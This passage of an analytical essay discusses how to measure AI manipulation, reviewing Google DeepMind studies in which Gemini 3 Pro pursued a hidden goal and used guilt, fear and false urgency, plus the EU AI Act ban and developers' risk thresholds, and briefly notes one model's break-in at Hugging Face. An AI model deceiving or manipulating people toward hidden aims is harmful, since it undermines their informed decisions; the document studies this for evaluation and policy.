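A simpler approach is to ask people who changed their minds whether they endorse the change on reflection, but a trial doesn't reveal who those people are. Of 1,000 patients who get the false warning, 500 switch, and 100 of those would have switched anyway. Suppose that after learning the truth, 100 of the 500 still think they chose well. These could be the same 100 who would have switched without the warning, so the 20% endorsement rate doesn't show that any of the 400 people whose decisions it changed endorse the result.

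Asking people for their approval before they know the facts is even less useful. In the trials by Rathje and colleagues, people tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased, and the flattery may cause that kind of approval.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to measure manipulation separately from its effects. Rational persuasion, as they define it, uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and the persuader's goals are transparent. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They argue that the process of manipulation always harms people, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves, and that the outcome may harm them too. Under their definition, a deceptive warning would be manipulation even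 if every patient ignored it and M were zero.

The nine studies included 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Gemini 3 Pro had the same hidden goal when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics as when it was instructed not to deceive people.

The researchers had another AI model check the replies in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the version without them. A model can therefore use manipulative tactics without being told to, at least when it has a hidden goal.

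The first version's replies contained manipulative cues more than three times as often, but on public policy it was not significantly more effective by any of the four measures of belief and behavior. It was significantly better at strengthening people's existing views on investments and at reversing their views on supplements. A large effect is therefore poor evidence that an AI has manipulated people, and an AI that uses few manipulative cues may still have a large effect. The earlier finding that a model allowed to make up evidence was no more persuasive supports this conclusion.

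However, the comparison doesn't fully separate manipulation from information, because both versions hid their goal and so neither meets the researchers' definition of rational persuasion. A third version that was accurate and open about its goal would show how much influence remains without concealment.

People changed their beliefs more often in conversations where the AI made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other groups, and less often where it appealed to fear or guilt. But nobody randomized these cues, so the correlations don't show that fear backfires. The AI may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, just as Dahl's President may make his appeals during a crisis.

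Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, which can't be converted into amounts of power without a baseline probability. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67% (M = 0.17), but a 2% chance to only 3.9% (M = 0.019).

Participants learned the truth at the end from a video and a text, and had to pass a quiz about it. This was a good safeguard, but it came after the last measurements, so the studies don't show how many people changed their minds back afterward.

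### The EU's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation by AI. One of its conditions, that the AI must cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", closely resembles Dahl's idea of power. But *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), explains that a practice is illegal under this rule only if it meets all the conditions.

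| Condition | True warning | False warning | Evidence a trial could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No | Possibly | Records of what the AI did |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | No | Probably | Decisions after disclosure or correction |
| It causes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Yes | Yes | M |
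| It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | No | Probably, through strokes | Health outcomes |

M is evidence for only the third condition. A company whose AI gave people accurate information they badly needed could have an M near 1 and still be well within the law.

The ban covers AI systems with the aim or the effect of materially distorting behavior. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that under the European Commission's guidelines, no human has to intend to deceive anyone, as long as the AI system uses the banned techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban can apply without an intention to manipulate. The law is therefore close to Dahl on intent, but its harm condition is closer to Lukes's original definition, except that the person harmed can be someone other than the person the AI influenced.

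According to DLA Piper, the guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but explains the AI system's objectives and how it works. Trials of disclosure are therefore directly relevant. In many persuasion trials, researchers told the AI to hide its aim, so those trials don't measure lawful persuasion in this sense. Hiding its aim wouldn't by itself put such a chatbot under the ban, because the guidelines exclude systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

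The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, applies to the developers of the most capable models rather than to particular uses. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that they should assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, including through persuasion and personalized targeting as well as deception. A developer may therefore have to study a model's persuasive effect even if nobody has used the model in a way that Article 5 bans.

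### Developers' thresholds

Google and OpenAI both now list harmful manipulation as a serious risk, but they disagree about the value of testing for it before release. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for it in September 2025. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and does not specify what effect size would count as substantial.

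Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. The information cards in its manipulation studies fit that baseline fairly well, but a control group that chats with another AI does not. If a model reaches the threshold, Google recommends protecting it from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It doesn't recommend stronger and more expensive security, because manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

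OpenAI went in the other direction for a while, removing persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

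OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU Code and a California law. The document covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand.

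Monitoring is useful because it can show who is using a model for propaganda and how many people they reach, which a trial can't. But a record of conversations, like Dahl's roll calls, doesn't show what people would have done otherwise. A company that finds 10,000 conversations with a deceptive chatbot still needs M to estimate how many decisions the chatbot changed.

OpenAI's policy may change again. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was responding to one model's hacking abilities and another's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, not to concerns about persuasion.

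Neither company's policy turns an effect size into a decision, and a trial could hardly provide all the evidence needed for one. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because causing participants real harm would be unethical. Their results indicate that Gemini 3 Pro, with a hidden goal, changed some beliefs and small choices more than one-sided cards did. Whether it could cause severe harm depends on assumptions about who would use it, how many people they would reach and what those people would decide. A weak result doesn't prove that a model is safe either. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, as Hardt and colleagues' definition of performative power would suggest.

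### From an average to one person's decision

A regulator or court may want to know whether an AI changed a particular person's decision. A trial can't answer that with certainty, but it can give a minimum probability for someone about whom nothing else is known. If $p_1$ is the share who choose x with the AI and $p_0$ the share who do so without it, then among people who chose x after using the AI,

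$$\text{share who would not have chosen it otherwise} \;\ge\; \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For the patients who switched blood thinners after the warning, this is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. So a patient who switched probably did so because of the warning, whether or not the warning was true.

The same M can support very different conclusions about individuals. If an AI raises the share of people who buy a risky investment from 5% to 15%, M is 0.10, and at least two-thirds of the buyers would not have bought it otherwise. If the AI raises the share from 50% to 60%, M is still 0.10, but that minimum is only a sixth. A buyer in the second case would need other evidence to show that the AI probably changed their decision.
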